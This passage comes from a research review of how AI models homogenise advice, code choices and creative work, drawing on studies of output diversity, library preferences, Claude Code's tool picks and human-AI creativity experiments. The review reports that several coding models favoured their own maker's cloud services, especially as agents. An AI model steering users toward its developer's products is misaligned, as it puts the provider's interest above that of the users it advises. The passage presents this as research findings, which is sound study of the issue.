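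In Wenger and Kenett's data, answers from different companies' models were barely more varied than answers from one company's models. Five models from Meta's Llama family had an average distance of 0.441, compared with 0.445 for models from separate companies, although such a small sample could easily miss a modest difference.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, measured the effect of switching models more precisely. They compared three average distances: between two answers from the same model (*D*<sub>same</sub>), between answers from different models to the same request (*D*<sub>different</sub>), and between answers picked at random from all models and requests (*D*<sub>random</sub>). Their score is

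*N* = (*D*<sub>random</sub> − *D*<sub>different</sub>) / (*D*<sub>random</sub> − *D*<sub>same</sub>).

*N* is 1 if a second model adds no more variety than asking the first one again, and 0 if its answer is as different as a random one. For 18 models, the embedding distances give (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.91, so switching models moves only about a tenth of the way from a repeat answer to a random one. On a measure of shared wording, *N* was 0.34. Different models tend to say similar things in different words, so a user who consults two of them may think their answers differ more than they do.

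Embeddings also miss some differences in content. Qiu and colleagues had people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning. Embedding similarity correlated with these ratings at 0.42, while a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence reached 0.61. With the sentence-level method, *N* fell to 0.81.

### Whether newer models are more alike

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average embedding distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the unusual-uses test, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on Jiang and colleagues' more realistic requests.

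Qiu and colleagues followed five families of openly available models from 2024 to 2026 and also found that embedding distance between families fell, by 10%. But sentence-level distance between them rose by almost 10%, and the families became less alike on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. Individual models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed.

These results are compatible if models increasingly recommend the same general approach but differ in the details. For example, two assistants might both advise a team to rent a hosted database but name different suppliers. The embeddings of the two answers could be close even though the recommended products differ.

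Wright and colleagues found that newer models offer a wider variety of factual claims, which points to a more favorable trend. Many of Qiu and colleagues' measures concern length, layout and wording, so a model could become more repetitive in style while offering more facts. A falling embedding distance is therefore weak evidence that people who use different assistants will make more similar decisions.

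### Why models give similar answers

Models may give similar answers because they learn from the same text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of models' legal judgments, points to shared collections of web pages and similar designs and tuning methods. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that some models have learned from text that other models wrote, but say the exact causes are unclear. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot easily test how much of the similarity comes from it.

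The evidence about tuning is better because some developers publish their models at each stage of training. A newly trained base model only continues text. To make it a useful assistant, developers usually train it on example answers, then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better (preference tuning), and finally with rewards for answers that pass some check (reinforcement learning).

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how varied the answers of Olmo 3, an open model, were at each stage of post-training. Olmo 3 has a Think version, which reasons before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. The table gives the average change across 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

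| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Preference tuning | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Preference tuning removed a good deal of variety from the Instruct version but little from the Think version, which had already lost most of its variety. Karouzos and colleagues link that early loss to the Think version's example answers, which came from only two other models, while the Instruct version was trained on a broader mixture. The two sets of examples differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of sources. Versions that skipped the first two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's variety.

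Preference tuning can narrow advice even when the preference behind it is mild. Suppose a base model recommends tool A in 40% of its answers, and raters who compare A with any alternative choose A 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Tuning raises the probability of preferred answers, with a penalty of strength *β* for moving away from the base model. In the standard theory, the best compromise multiplies A's odds by

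1.5<sup>1/*β*</sup>.

With *β* = 0.25, the multiplier is about 5, and A's share of the recommendations rises from 40% to 77%. With *β* = 0.1, it rises to 97%, so the tuned model hardly ever offers the alternative, even though the raters would have picked it in four comparisons out of ten. These numbers are invented, and real training may stop well short of the theoretical optimum. But Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which tuning to a single measure of preference gave majority views near-total dominance. The feedback loop through training data would also require this kind of exaggeration.

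Tuning can also make different models more alike. Qiu and colleagues found that the embedding distance between two open models, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, fell from 0.252 after training on example answers to 0.172 after preference tuning. Both come from the Allen Institute for AI, so they may have more in common than models from competing developers would.

Olmo 3 was trained partly on preference pairs judged by a GPT model rather than by people, and on example answers from models made by OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. A model trained on answers from other companies' models may pick up their habits as well as their skills. This is a concrete mechanism for Jiang and colleagues' suggestion, but neither Karouzos and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues measured how much of the similarity between companies' models it explains.

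### Libraries and programming languages

Some choices are easier to count in code than in essays, because the libraries a program uses are listed in its code. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models from 2023 and 2024 a set of 525 Python tasks that did not name a library. Every model used the same three libraries most: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. For some models, up to 45% of the tasks in which they imported NumPy had reference solutions that did not use it.

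Twist and colleagues also note that each model used only 32 to 39 libraries across all the tasks, although Python has thousands of popular ones. But the reference solutions used only 34, so the low count is weaker evidence that the models choose narrowly than it seems.

When asked to start a new web server project in Python, the models used Flask, which dates from 2010, in 88% of answers. They used FastAPI, a framework from 2018 that was gaining popularity faster, in 9%. But one of these older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used FastAPI more often than Flask.

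Twist and colleagues then described five projects for which Python is usually a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must respond very quickly, and asked each model 100 times to write the initial code. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. None of the models used Rust, a language designed for speed and safety.

For the trading platform, seven of the eight models mostly used Python. The results were very different for a web server that handles many requests at once:

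- Claude 3.5 Sonnet used JavaScript all 100 times.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku used Python all 100 times.
- Llama 3.2 used Go all 100 times.

Each of these models recommended the same language every time, but three developers who each consulted a different model would have gotten three different recommendations. Repetition within a model therefore reduces a group's diversity most when everyone uses the same model or when the models share a default.

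The models also often used a different language from the one they recommended. When Twist and colleagues asked them to rank languages for the same projects, the top-ranked language matched the one they used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. Some models left Python out of the ranking and then wrote the program in it. A developer who asks for a recommendation may therefore end up with a different tool from one who asks for a program, and a test of one kind of request is weak evidence about the other.

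Twist and colleagues doubt that the amount of Python code in existence is enough to explain Python's lead, because other languages were more widely used for most of the history of GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and a plain sample of its contents would give a more even mix. They suspect that model developers include extra Python in the training data or encourage its use during tuning.

Models may also perform better in popular programming languages. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 3,011 puzzles in nine languages. (The Matthew effect is the tendency of the rich to get richer.) DeepSeek-V3, the strongest of the five, solved the following shares of the puzzles on its first attempt.

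| Language | Popularity rank, June 2025 | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 1 | 80% |
| C | 3 | 68% |
| Go | 7 | 77% |
| Rust | 13 | 71% |
| Erlang | 46 | 24% |
| Racket | unranked | 21% |

Results dropped sharply in Erlang and Racket, which have very few public projects, and most of the failures in those two languages were programs that did not compile. Results did not fall steadily with popularity, however, since they were better in Go and Rust than in C.

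Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern for frameworks, although they measured the number of attempts needed instead of success rates. They had coding agents build 17 ordinary applications, such as a library management system, with each of six combinations of frameworks. The experimenters helped only by passing error messages back to the agent. Popular combinations such as React with Express often worked within one to three attempts. The least common combination, SolidJS with Actix, often took more than five or never worked. On a separate set of specialized systems, code using mainstream tools typically needed one or two rounds of correction, while code using niche tools needed five to ten.

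Gu and colleagues attribute these gaps to training data, but they did not test this by training models on different amounts of code. Newer frameworks may also be harder to use because they are less mature. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may have narrowed the gaps. While the gaps last, defaulting to popular tools makes some sense for the individual user, who is more likely to get a working program.

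### Products from the model's own maker

Several companies that develop AI models also sell cloud services, so they have an interest in which tools their models choose. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* reports a test with 20 kinds of programming task, such as storing files or converting speech to text, for which several companies offer comparable services. The researchers measured how often a model chose its own maker's service. Because any model might choose a popular service, they then subtracted the rate at which three models with no tie to that company chose the same service.

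When the models wrote a single piece of code, six of the ten with ties to a cloud provider showed a significant preference for that provider. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest preference, choosing Google's services 18.8 percentage points more often than the comparison models did. The difference grew to 39.2 points when it worked as an agent building a ten-file project. All seven affiliated models tested as agents leaned toward their maker's services, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had chosen Google less often than the comparison models when writing a single piece of code.

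An early choice also tended to carry over to later files. If Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google accounted for about 90% of the choices in later files for unrelated tasks. The figure was still about 75% when the model wrote one file at a time without seeing the later tasks, so planning the whole project in advance could explain only part of the pattern. Listing the alternatives in the prompt did not reliably weaken the bias. The test did not establish why the models made these choices, and it covered no Anthropic models.

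When AI assistants favor their own makers' products, each assistant's users become more alike, but the whole population can become more varied. Suppose three cloud providers each make an assistant, and the assistants have equal numbers of users. If all three assistants recommend the same provider 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, two random users get the same recommendation 44% of the time. If each assistant instead recommends its own maker 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, two users of the same assistant still match 44% of the time, but users of different assistants match only 28% of the time. Across the whole population, two random users then match 33% of the time. This gain in variety disappears if nearly everyone uses the same assistant.

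### What Claude Code installs

Ong and Vikati, whose database results appeared earlier, ran the largest test of open-ended requests to a coding agent. They sent Claude Code 2,430 requests in 20 categories, using three models, four small projects and five wordings per category. About 85% of the responses had a clear first choice. GitHub Actions, which automatically tests and releases software, took 94% of the choices in its category, and the payment service Stripe took 91%. Redux, a long-established tool for managing data in web applications, was never the first choice, although Claude Code mentioned it 23 times.

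The choices depended heavily on the project. For hosting, Claude Code always chose Vercel for the two web applications written in JavaScript or a closely related language, but chose Railway 82% of the time for the Python project. Averages across projects can therefore hide how similar the advice is for people with the same kind of project. PostgreSQL made up 58% of database choices overall, but 90% in one web application and much less in another, where Supabase led with 70%. Two teams with the first kind of project would both get PostgreSQL as the recommendation at least 81% of the time.

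Wording mattered less. Rephrasing a request changed the leading tool in about a quarter of cases. When the same request was repeated exactly, all three runs agreed 73% of the time.

Ong and Vikati found that Claude Code sometimes built its own solution in 12 of the 20 categories, and that custom code made up 12% of all first choices. It was the most common choice in only three categories: switches for turning features on and off (69%), user login (48%) and live updates (21%). Their conclusion that Claude Code prefers to build its own solution in all 12 is therefore too strong. When they reviewed 50 of the custom-code cases by hand, about 80% were clearly built from scratch, so the true share may be a little lower. Still, an agent that writes its own login system reduces dependence on a few suppliers, even if many of its systems have the same design.

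Newer models also chose newer tools, which goes against the fear that AI advice will keep everyone on old ones. For connecting a JavaScript application to its database, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma, from 2019, in 79% of answers and Drizzle, from 2022, in 21%. Claude Opus 4.5 chose Drizzle 60% of the time, and Opus 4.6 chose it every time. Each percentage comes from at most 15 answers. Sonnet is also a different line of models from Opus, so comparing the two Opus models gives better evidence of a trend.

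However, the newer model's recommendations were less varied. Two users of Sonnet 4.5 would have received the same tool about two-thirds of the time, while two users of Opus 4.6 would always have received Drizzle. A new model can thus replace one convention with another very quickly, as could happen with a shared adviser in the theoretical models.

These results come from one company's test of one agent, Claude Code, which also extracted the choices from its own responses. The projects were small and new, written mostly in JavaScript and Python, so the results may not apply to large existing systems. Ong's later comparison with OpenAI's Codex shows that some of these defaults are specific to Claude Code and others are more widely shared.

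### Strategy and design

Advice about organizations is harder to judge because nobody can simply run a strategy to see whether it works, as they can with a program. Romasanta and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by asking either-or questions, and the models mostly tended to favor the same options.

Two advisers answering a two-option question will often agree by chance. If they flip coins, they agree half the time. If each independently chooses the same option 80% of the time, they agree in 68% of cases, and at 95% they agree in about 90%. How strongly a model favors one option therefore matters more than whether it favors one at all. It also matters whether the model changes its recommendation when a company's circumstances favor the other option. A chain of clinics with uneven standards may need more central control, while a software firm whose managers delay every decision may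 need less. A model that recommended decentralization to both would give one of them bad advice, even if decentralization were the better policy on average.

Design problems allow more varied answers than either-or questions. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested ways of prompting models to be more creative on design problems and found that models from different companies proposed similar solutions, most of them digital. Some prompts made individual ideas more unusual but did not widen the overall range of ideas. If this pattern holds more generally, a city that asks several assistants how to reduce loneliness among older residents may get many suggestions for apps and fewer for benches or lunch clubs.

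### From a recommendation to a decision

Tests of this kind can make advice look more uniform than it is in practice because they use fixed questions, while real users' questions vary. A user may mention a budget, a deadline or a tool that the team already knows, and Ong and Vikati's results for different projects show how much such details can change the advice. Of the 357 responses in which they found no clear choice, 136 were requests for more information. In a real conversation, the user's reply to such a request might have led to an unusual recommendation.

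People can also reject the advice, which these tests cannot detect. An agent that installs a library makes the choice for the user, but the user may notice and replace the library. Someone who reads a list of business ideas can ignore all of them.

Some of the variety that models lose during tuning consists of mistakes, so the frequency of an answer doesn't show that it is bad. Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers to separate the loss of wrong answers from narrowing among correct ones. On one set of short programming problems, narrowing among correct solutions accounted for only 38% of the lost variety, and the removal of wrong solutions accounted for the rest. On a test of following instructions, narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83%.

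When a task has no single correct answer, higher quality can come with less variety. Karouzos and colleagues had the base version and two tuned versions of Olmo 3 each write 16 stories per prompt. By their measure, the base model's 16 stories had as much variety as about seven completely different stories, while 16 from either tuned version had as much as about 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred the tuned versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A tuned version is therefore the better choice for someone who wants one story, but an editor who receives stories from 16 people who each used a tuned version may find many of them much the same.

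## Experiments with people who generate ideas and designs

Researchers have studied what people do with an AI model's advice by running experiments in which some participants work with a model and others without one.

### The first experiments

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could request a three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five ideas. Of the writers who could request ideas, 88% did. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

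Stories by writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by unaided writers. Usefulness included suiting the audience and being worth developing into a book. Writers who had done badly on a word test of creativity gained the most, while those who had done well gained little.

The stories in both AI groups were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured how close each story's embedding was to the average embedding of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases amount to 11% and 9% of that range. The range depends on the two most extreme scores, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how much variety the AI groups lost.

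The experiment could not show whether AI had narrowed each writer's thinking or had given different writers similar starting points, because each person wrote only one story. In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) distinguished these effects by having each person list many ideas. They recruited 36 people and analyzed results from 33. Everyone used both ChatGPT and Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic suggestions for artists, such as "Turn it upside down". Participants spent eight minutes on each of four problems. In two, they listed ways to improve a stuffed toy and a jigsaw puzzle. In the other two, they listed what would follow from an impossible event, such as gravity becoming very weak.

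Each person's ideas fell into an average of 8.6 categories with ChatGPT and 6.8 with the cards. Yet the group's ideas were closer together with ChatGPT, at an average distance from the center of 0.24, compared with 0.28 with the cards. Each person's ideas differed from one another about as much with either tool. ChatGPT therefore made the group's ideas more alike by suggesting similar ideas to different people, not by confining each person to one line of thought.

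The evidence from 33 people is not strong. If the two tools had the same effect, chance alone would produce a gap this large in the group's ideas about 4% of the time. Anderson and colleagues also found no clear difference in how many ideas were unique to one person.

The cards did not make ideas alike, which is a little surprising because everybody drew from the same small deck. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people have to interpret a cryptic card, and do so in their own ways, whereas ChatGPT's suggestions are ready to use. Most participants pasted the problem straight into ChatGPT, but only one copied an entire answer without selecting or changing anything, so ordinary selecting and editing did not remove the similarity.

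The most extreme result came from a toy. In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School reanalyzed experiments by Lee and Chung in which each participant submitted one idea. The original experiments had found that ChatGPT users' ideas were more original and useful than those of people who worked unaided or used a search engine, as Penn Today reports. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with others, and nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Only 6% of the ChatGPT users' ideas were unique, compared with all of the unaided group's, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?*

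The share of unique ideas depends on the size of the group, because repeats become more likely as more people answer, even without AI. But nine people seem unlikely to have arrived at "Build-a-Breeze Castle" without a common source. HR Dive reports that ChatGPT users produced a narrower set of ideas across all five experiments, not only in the toy task.

### Design fixation and image generators

Designers tend to stay close to examples they have already seen, which researchers call design fixation. An image generator might reduce fixation by showing a designer something new, or it might supply more examples to stay close to.

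In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 60 people with some visual design experience to sketch characters for a caring, intelligent chatbot. The instructions included an example character with 14 distinctive features. Twenty people had no aid, 20 could use Google's image search, and 20 could use Midjourney, an AI image generator. Participants sketched for 20 minutes, and two raters then counted how many of the example's features appeared in each sketch. Raters also sorted all 277 sketches into 83 types.

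A typical sketch had an estimated 24% of the example's 14 features (about 3.3) when people worked unaided, 33% (4.6) with image search and 35% (4.9) with Midjourney. Midjourney increased fixation, but image search increased it nearly as much, and the difference between the two is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. Much of the fixation may come from looking at pictures while designing, which people did long before AI. Both tools also took time away from drawing, and people who had them tended to produce fewer sketches.

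Fixation on the example is weak evidence of whether participants' designs resembled one another. The study's originality score is better evidence because it gives the share of other participants who drew nothing of the same type. For unaided sketches, this share averaged 86%. Midjourney lowered it by about 3 percentage points, a small reduction in collective diversity by this measure. Image search lowered it by about 1 point, which could easily be chance.

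Interviews suggested that people could become fixated while writing their prompts, before Midjourney had shown them anything. Their fixation could also shift from the original example to Midjourney's pictures. Counting features of the original example would miss fixation on those pictures, so the image generator's effect may be larger than the count indicates.

The results are compatible with those of Anderson and colleagues, who saw no sign of fixation in individuals. Their participants had no example to copy and worked with text instead of pictures.

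### Dividing the work between people and AI

Participants in these experiments mostly decided for themselves how to use the AI. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, instead told people which parts of the task to give the AI. In their classroom study, 285 students each wrote a 1,000-word story without AI on the first day. On the second day, each wrote another with ChatGPT 3.5, following one of three randomly assigned procedures. The table shows how similar the stories were to others written in the same way. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and the second uses genre labels assigned by another AI model.

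| Procedure | Similarity of stories | Similarity of genres |
|---|---|---|
| Student wrote without AI | 0.647 | 0.532 |
| Student planned, AI drafted and edited | 0.710 | 0.533 |
| Student and AI worked together throughout | 0.743 | 0.527 |
| AI planned, drafted and edited, student approved | 0.779 | 0.592 |

When students did the planning, their stories became more alike overall, but the mix of genres was as varied as without AI. This could mean that ChatGPT mainly affected the surface form, but overall similarity was measured with embeddings, which also reflect plot. When ChatGPT did the planning, the mix of genres also became less varied across the group, even though the average story combined more genres (4.1, compared with 3.5 without AI).

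Letting ChatGPT plan did not save time compared with the other two AI procedures, and it led to a worse change in quality than working with ChatGPT throughout. Writers who develop the idea themselves and let ChatGPT draft the text therefore seem to lose little, at least with a model of that age.

The comparisons among the three AI procedures are more reliable than those with the first row. Everyone wrote without AI first, so practice, fatigue or the novelty of the second day might explain part of the difference. The rules were also stricter than in ordinary use, since students who only approved the AI's work could not offer ideas of their own.

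These results fit Burtch's argument that convergence depends on which choices people delegate. Hosanagar and Ahn expect something similar in product development and advertising, where a team settles on a concept before producing it, but they say researchers still need to test this directly. A product team might keep its variety if it delegates only the drawings but lose it if it asks AI for the concept.

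### Nineteen studies combined

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) is a meta-analysis that pools 61 results from 19 studies comparing people who used generative AI with people who worked without it. On average, those who used it produced work that was more alike.

*Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, reports an effect size of *d* = 0.334, meaning that the two groups' average similarity scores differ by about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen AI-assisted work will have a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen unaided one 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Because *d* measures the gap relative to the spread of scores, it does not mean that diversity fell by a third.

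De Rooij and Biskjaer found a stronger effect when the task constrained the answer. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives improving public transportation as an example of such a task, in contrast to open-ended exercises such as listing creative uses for a paperclip. The brick-and-fan toy also fits this pattern because the task specifies both components.

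Requests for software or business advice usually have a definite goal and several constraints, so the average effect across all tasks may understate the effect on these requests. But constrained problems are more likely to have a best answer, and if AI helps more people find it, their answers will become more similar and better. The meta-analysis measured how similar the results were, so its findings could reflect either this improvement or a loss of good alternatives.

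A separate meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found that working with AI improved creative performance slightly but consistently. Together, the two averages resemble Doshi and Hauser's result, in which individual stories improved but were less varied as a group.

The conference paper describes the homogenizing effect as subtle in isolated instances but consequential through widespread use. The share of the population that uses an assistant matters much more than the number of users. If a million people use the same assistant in the same way, their results should differ from one another about as much, on average, as those of 50 people would. A trial with one AI group and one unaided group does not vary the share of people who use the assistant.

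### How diversity changes as more people use AI

Nguyen and colleagues calculated what would happen at every level of use. In four of their tasks, people proposed a creative scientific hypothesis, for example to explain why stars are disappearing from the night sky one by one. In the other four, people wrote a story of three to five sentences containing three given words. The researchers collected about 50 results per task for unaided people and for each of three ways of using one model, Qwen3-235B:

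- The model produced the answer and the user copied it. No participants were necessary here, so the researchers simply collected the model's own answers.
- The model wrote a draft and a person edited it.
- A person wrote a draft and the model edited it.

Quality generally rose and diversity generally fell as the share of AI users increased. Copying had the largest effect on both. The two shared methods preserved more variety than copying but less than people had when working alone. Raters gave higher marks when the model edited a person's draft than when a person edited the model's, but only the second method saved much time. (When the model merely suggested ideas and people wrote the answers, diversity stayed close to the unaided level.)

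The paper's examples illustrate the loss of variety. One person explained the disappearing stars as an artist erasing an illusion, another as a cloud crossing the galaxy and a third as aliens draining the stars' energy. Three of the model's answers involved a sheet of dark matter, a sheet of organisms resembling dark matter and a living wave of dark matter.

In a separate check using GPT-5.4, Nguyen and colleagues asked three people to sort sets of 20 hypotheses into groups that expressed the same idea. Sets from unaided people contained 7.5 different ideas on average, while the model's contained 1.8. On the researchers' embedding measure, the model's answers were 33% as diverse as those of unaided people, close to the 24% from the human sorting. The embedding scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the number of groups across the ten sets, so the measured decline reflects a difference that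 readers can see.

To find the diversity of a population in which only some people use AI, imagine drawing two results at random. Let *x* be the share of people who use it. The chance that both results come from unaided people is (1 − *x*)², the chance that both come from AI users is *x*², and the chance of one of each is 2*x*(1 − *x*). Weighting the average distance for each kind of pair by its probability gives

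*D*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)²*D*<sub>HH</sub> + *x*²*D*<sub>AA</sub> + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*D*<sub>HA</sub>,

where *D*<sub>HH</sub> is the average distance between two unaided results, *D*<sub>AA</sub> is the distance between two AI-assisted results, and *D*<sub>HA</sub> is the distance between an unaided result and an assisted one.

Suppose the average distance between two people's ideas is 0.6 if neither uses AI, 0.3 if both do, and 0.6 if only one does. With no AI users, diversity is 0.6. When half the population uses AI, it is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.525. When everyone does, it is 0.3. The first half of the population to adopt AI lowers diversity by 0.075, and the second half lowers it by 0.225, three times as much.

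The distance between the two groups determines what happens early on. The table keeps the other two distances at 0.6 and 0.3.

| Distance between groups | No users | 20% use AI | 50% use AI | Everyone uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.556 | 0.475 | 0.300 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.588 | 0.525 | 0.300 |
| 0.7 | 0.600 | 0.620 | 0.575 | 0.300 |

In the last row, the AI-assisted results are similar to one another but unlike what people produce unaided, so the first few users add something new to the collection. Diversity peaks when 20% of people use AI, returns to its original level at 40% and then falls below it. In general, early use raises diversity if assisted results differ more from unaided ones than unaided results differ from each other. In the first row, assisted results are closer to unaided ones, so diversity falls from the start.

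A small trial can mislead in either direction for this reason. If a company gives an assistant to a tenth of its designers and compares the whole department's work with last year's, it may find no loss of variety, or even a gain, but variety could still fall if everyone used the assistant. A laboratory trial that compares 50 AI users with 50 unaided people estimates the loss at full adoption, which may be much greater than the loss where few people use AI. Researchers can also use such a trial to estimate the loss at partial adoption if they measure how much the two groups' work differs.

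Small trials also have trouble detecting a modest effect. By the usual formula for comparing two independent groups, a trial needs about 140 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.334. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues had 20 per group. A design like Anderson and colleagues', in which each person tries both tools, needs fewer people. Similarity scores are harder to analyze because each one depends on other people's results, so the 1,225 pairs formed from 50 writers' stories are not 1,225 independent observations.

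### When people choose for themselves

The formula assumes that people who choose AI would otherwise have produced the same sort of work as those who decline it. That could easily be wrong. If the people with the most unusual ideas decline it, they will keep the population's work more varied than the formula predicts.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this by letting new participants decide whether to accept help from GPT-5.4 on the hypothesis tasks. Half of those who could copy the model's answers did so, and the group's diversity was 84% of the unaided level, close to the 83% predicted by mixing results from people who had no choice about accepting help. When the model supplied a draft to edit, 53% accepted it, and diversity was 94% of the unaided level, compared with a predicted 91%. The predictions were good for diversity but less good for quality, which was lower than predicted in both cases.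 Each group had only about 50 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between people who accept help and people who refuse it.

These figures also show that the loss of diversity under partial adoption can understate the loss under full adoption. When half the participants copied GPT-5.4, the group kept 84% of its diversity, a loss of 16%. In the separate sorting study, the model's own answers had only about a third of the diversity of unaided work, so full adoption would mean a loss of about two-thirds, roughly twice the 32% that a straight-line estimate would give. The comparison is rough because the sorting study used only two of the four tasks.

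How much each user relies on the model also matters. Nguyen and colleagues fitted a version of the formula that multiplies the share of users by the model's influence on each assisted result, a number between 0 and 1. In the example with distances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6, if everyone uses the model and its influence is 0.5, diversity falls to 0.525, the same as when half the people copy the model outright. When the researchers predicted diversity in a setting they had left out of the fit, this version's average error was 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.031 for a version based only on the share of users. Both errors come from the same eight tasks, and the formula may do worse on others.

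The formula also treats unaided work as fixed. Outside a laboratory, people who don't use an assistant still read code, essays and product descriptions by people who do. If they pick up the same ideas, unaided results will become more similar too. None of the trials that compare separate individuals would show this.

### After people stop using AI

People's work may stay more alike even after they stop using AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer found what they call preliminary evidence of this in the few studies that gave people a new creative task after they had used AI. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Creative Scar without Generative AI* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) as also finding that homogenization continued after people lost access to AI.

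The effect has several possible explanations. People might remember a particular suggestion and reuse it, which would matter mostly on closely related tasks. They might have learned a general way of approaching problems, which could affect much more of their work. Or the people who did the first task without AI may have improved by practicing coming up with their own ideas, so a later gap between the groups could partly reflect that improvement rather than lasting harm from AI. Experiments that measure everyone's work before the first task as well as after it would help separate these explanations.

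In Anderson and colleagues' study, some people used ChatGPT first and the cards second. If ChatGPT still influenced them while they used the cards, the study would have underestimated the difference between the two tools. Hosanagar and Ahn avoided this problem by always having people work without AI first, but because of that fixed order they could not rule out effects of practice and fatigue.

### From short tasks to real projects

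Real projects last much longer than any of these tasks. Participants had eight minutes per problem in Anderson and colleagues' study, 20 minutes in the sketching study and 105 minutes per story in Hosanagar and Ahn's. A team that works on a project for months has time to become dissatisfied with its first idea, but also to build so much on a default that it becomes hard to change.

Participants had less reason than professionals to care about the result, since most worked for a small payment, a gift card or course credit, and nobody's job depended on it. That may have made them quicker to accept whatever the model offered. But several of the experiments asked for originality. Anderson and colleagues, for example, told people to think of ideas that nobody else would have. Someone who needs a tool to store customer records doesn't want that kind of originality, so ordinary users may be happier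 with a common answer than these participants were.

Everyone in an experiment gets the same problem in the same words, as in tests of models alone, so the results may exaggerate how similar real teams' designs would become. If participants in the unaided groups secretly used AI, their ideas would be less varied and the results would understate AI's effect.

Many of these experiments used old models. Doshi and Hauser used GPT-4, Hosanagar and Ahn used ChatGPT 3.5, and Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues used Midjourney V4, still the default version when they ran their experiment in May 2023. Better models may produce more varied ideas, but people may also trust them more and edit their output less. People also use AI differently now. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that most of this research studied a person who remained in charge and received suggestions, whereas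 AI can now do much of the work itself. Someone who gives a coding agent a goal and accepts the finished program may be closer to Nguyen and colleagues' copying condition than to a writer who asks for one story idea.

Perhaps the biggest gap in these experiments is that they hardly tested whether ideas worked. Nobody had to build the toy from a brick and a fan or find out whether a child would play with it. In product design and engineering, a prototype that breaks can force a team to abandon the conventional solution, so AI's first suggestion may matter less. Test results could also lead teams to the same design if it clearly works best. The theoretical models of collective search depend heavily on this kind of feedback, which experiments can't provide if they end when a participant submits an idea.

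De Rooij and Biskjaer did find a small loss of variety outside the laboratory, in studies comparing work such as published essays and visual art from before and after AI tools spread. But there were few such studies, and fashions in essays and art can change over the same years for reasons unrelated to AI.

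## Experiments with AI agents that do research

Researchers are beginning to hand entire studies to AI agents, much as programmers hand them entire programs. These agents read papers, propose hypotheses, write data analysis code, and draft reports. Each run costs little, so an experimenter can give many agents the same problem and see how much their decisions differ.

When AI agents choose what to study, they usually come up with a narrower range of ideas than people publish. But if someone else sets the question and the agents choose how to analyze the data, their choices can vary about as much as those of human experts, by some measures.

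### Choosing what to study

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 research ideas by pairing five language models with five agent frameworks, software that takes a model through a series of steps. The simplest framework prompted the model for an idea and kept the first answer. Others had the model criticize and revise its idea, act out a discussion between a postdoctoral researcher and a PhD student, or run a tournament among competing hypotheses. All of them prompted the model for novelty, and one called for an idea "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

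Each run began with the titles and abstracts of five related papers from one of 155 research areas across 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. In every framework except the simplest, the model could also search for other papers available at the time. Tang and Yang then compared the models' ideas with papers that people had written.

| Measure | Agents' ideas | People's papers |
|---|---|---|
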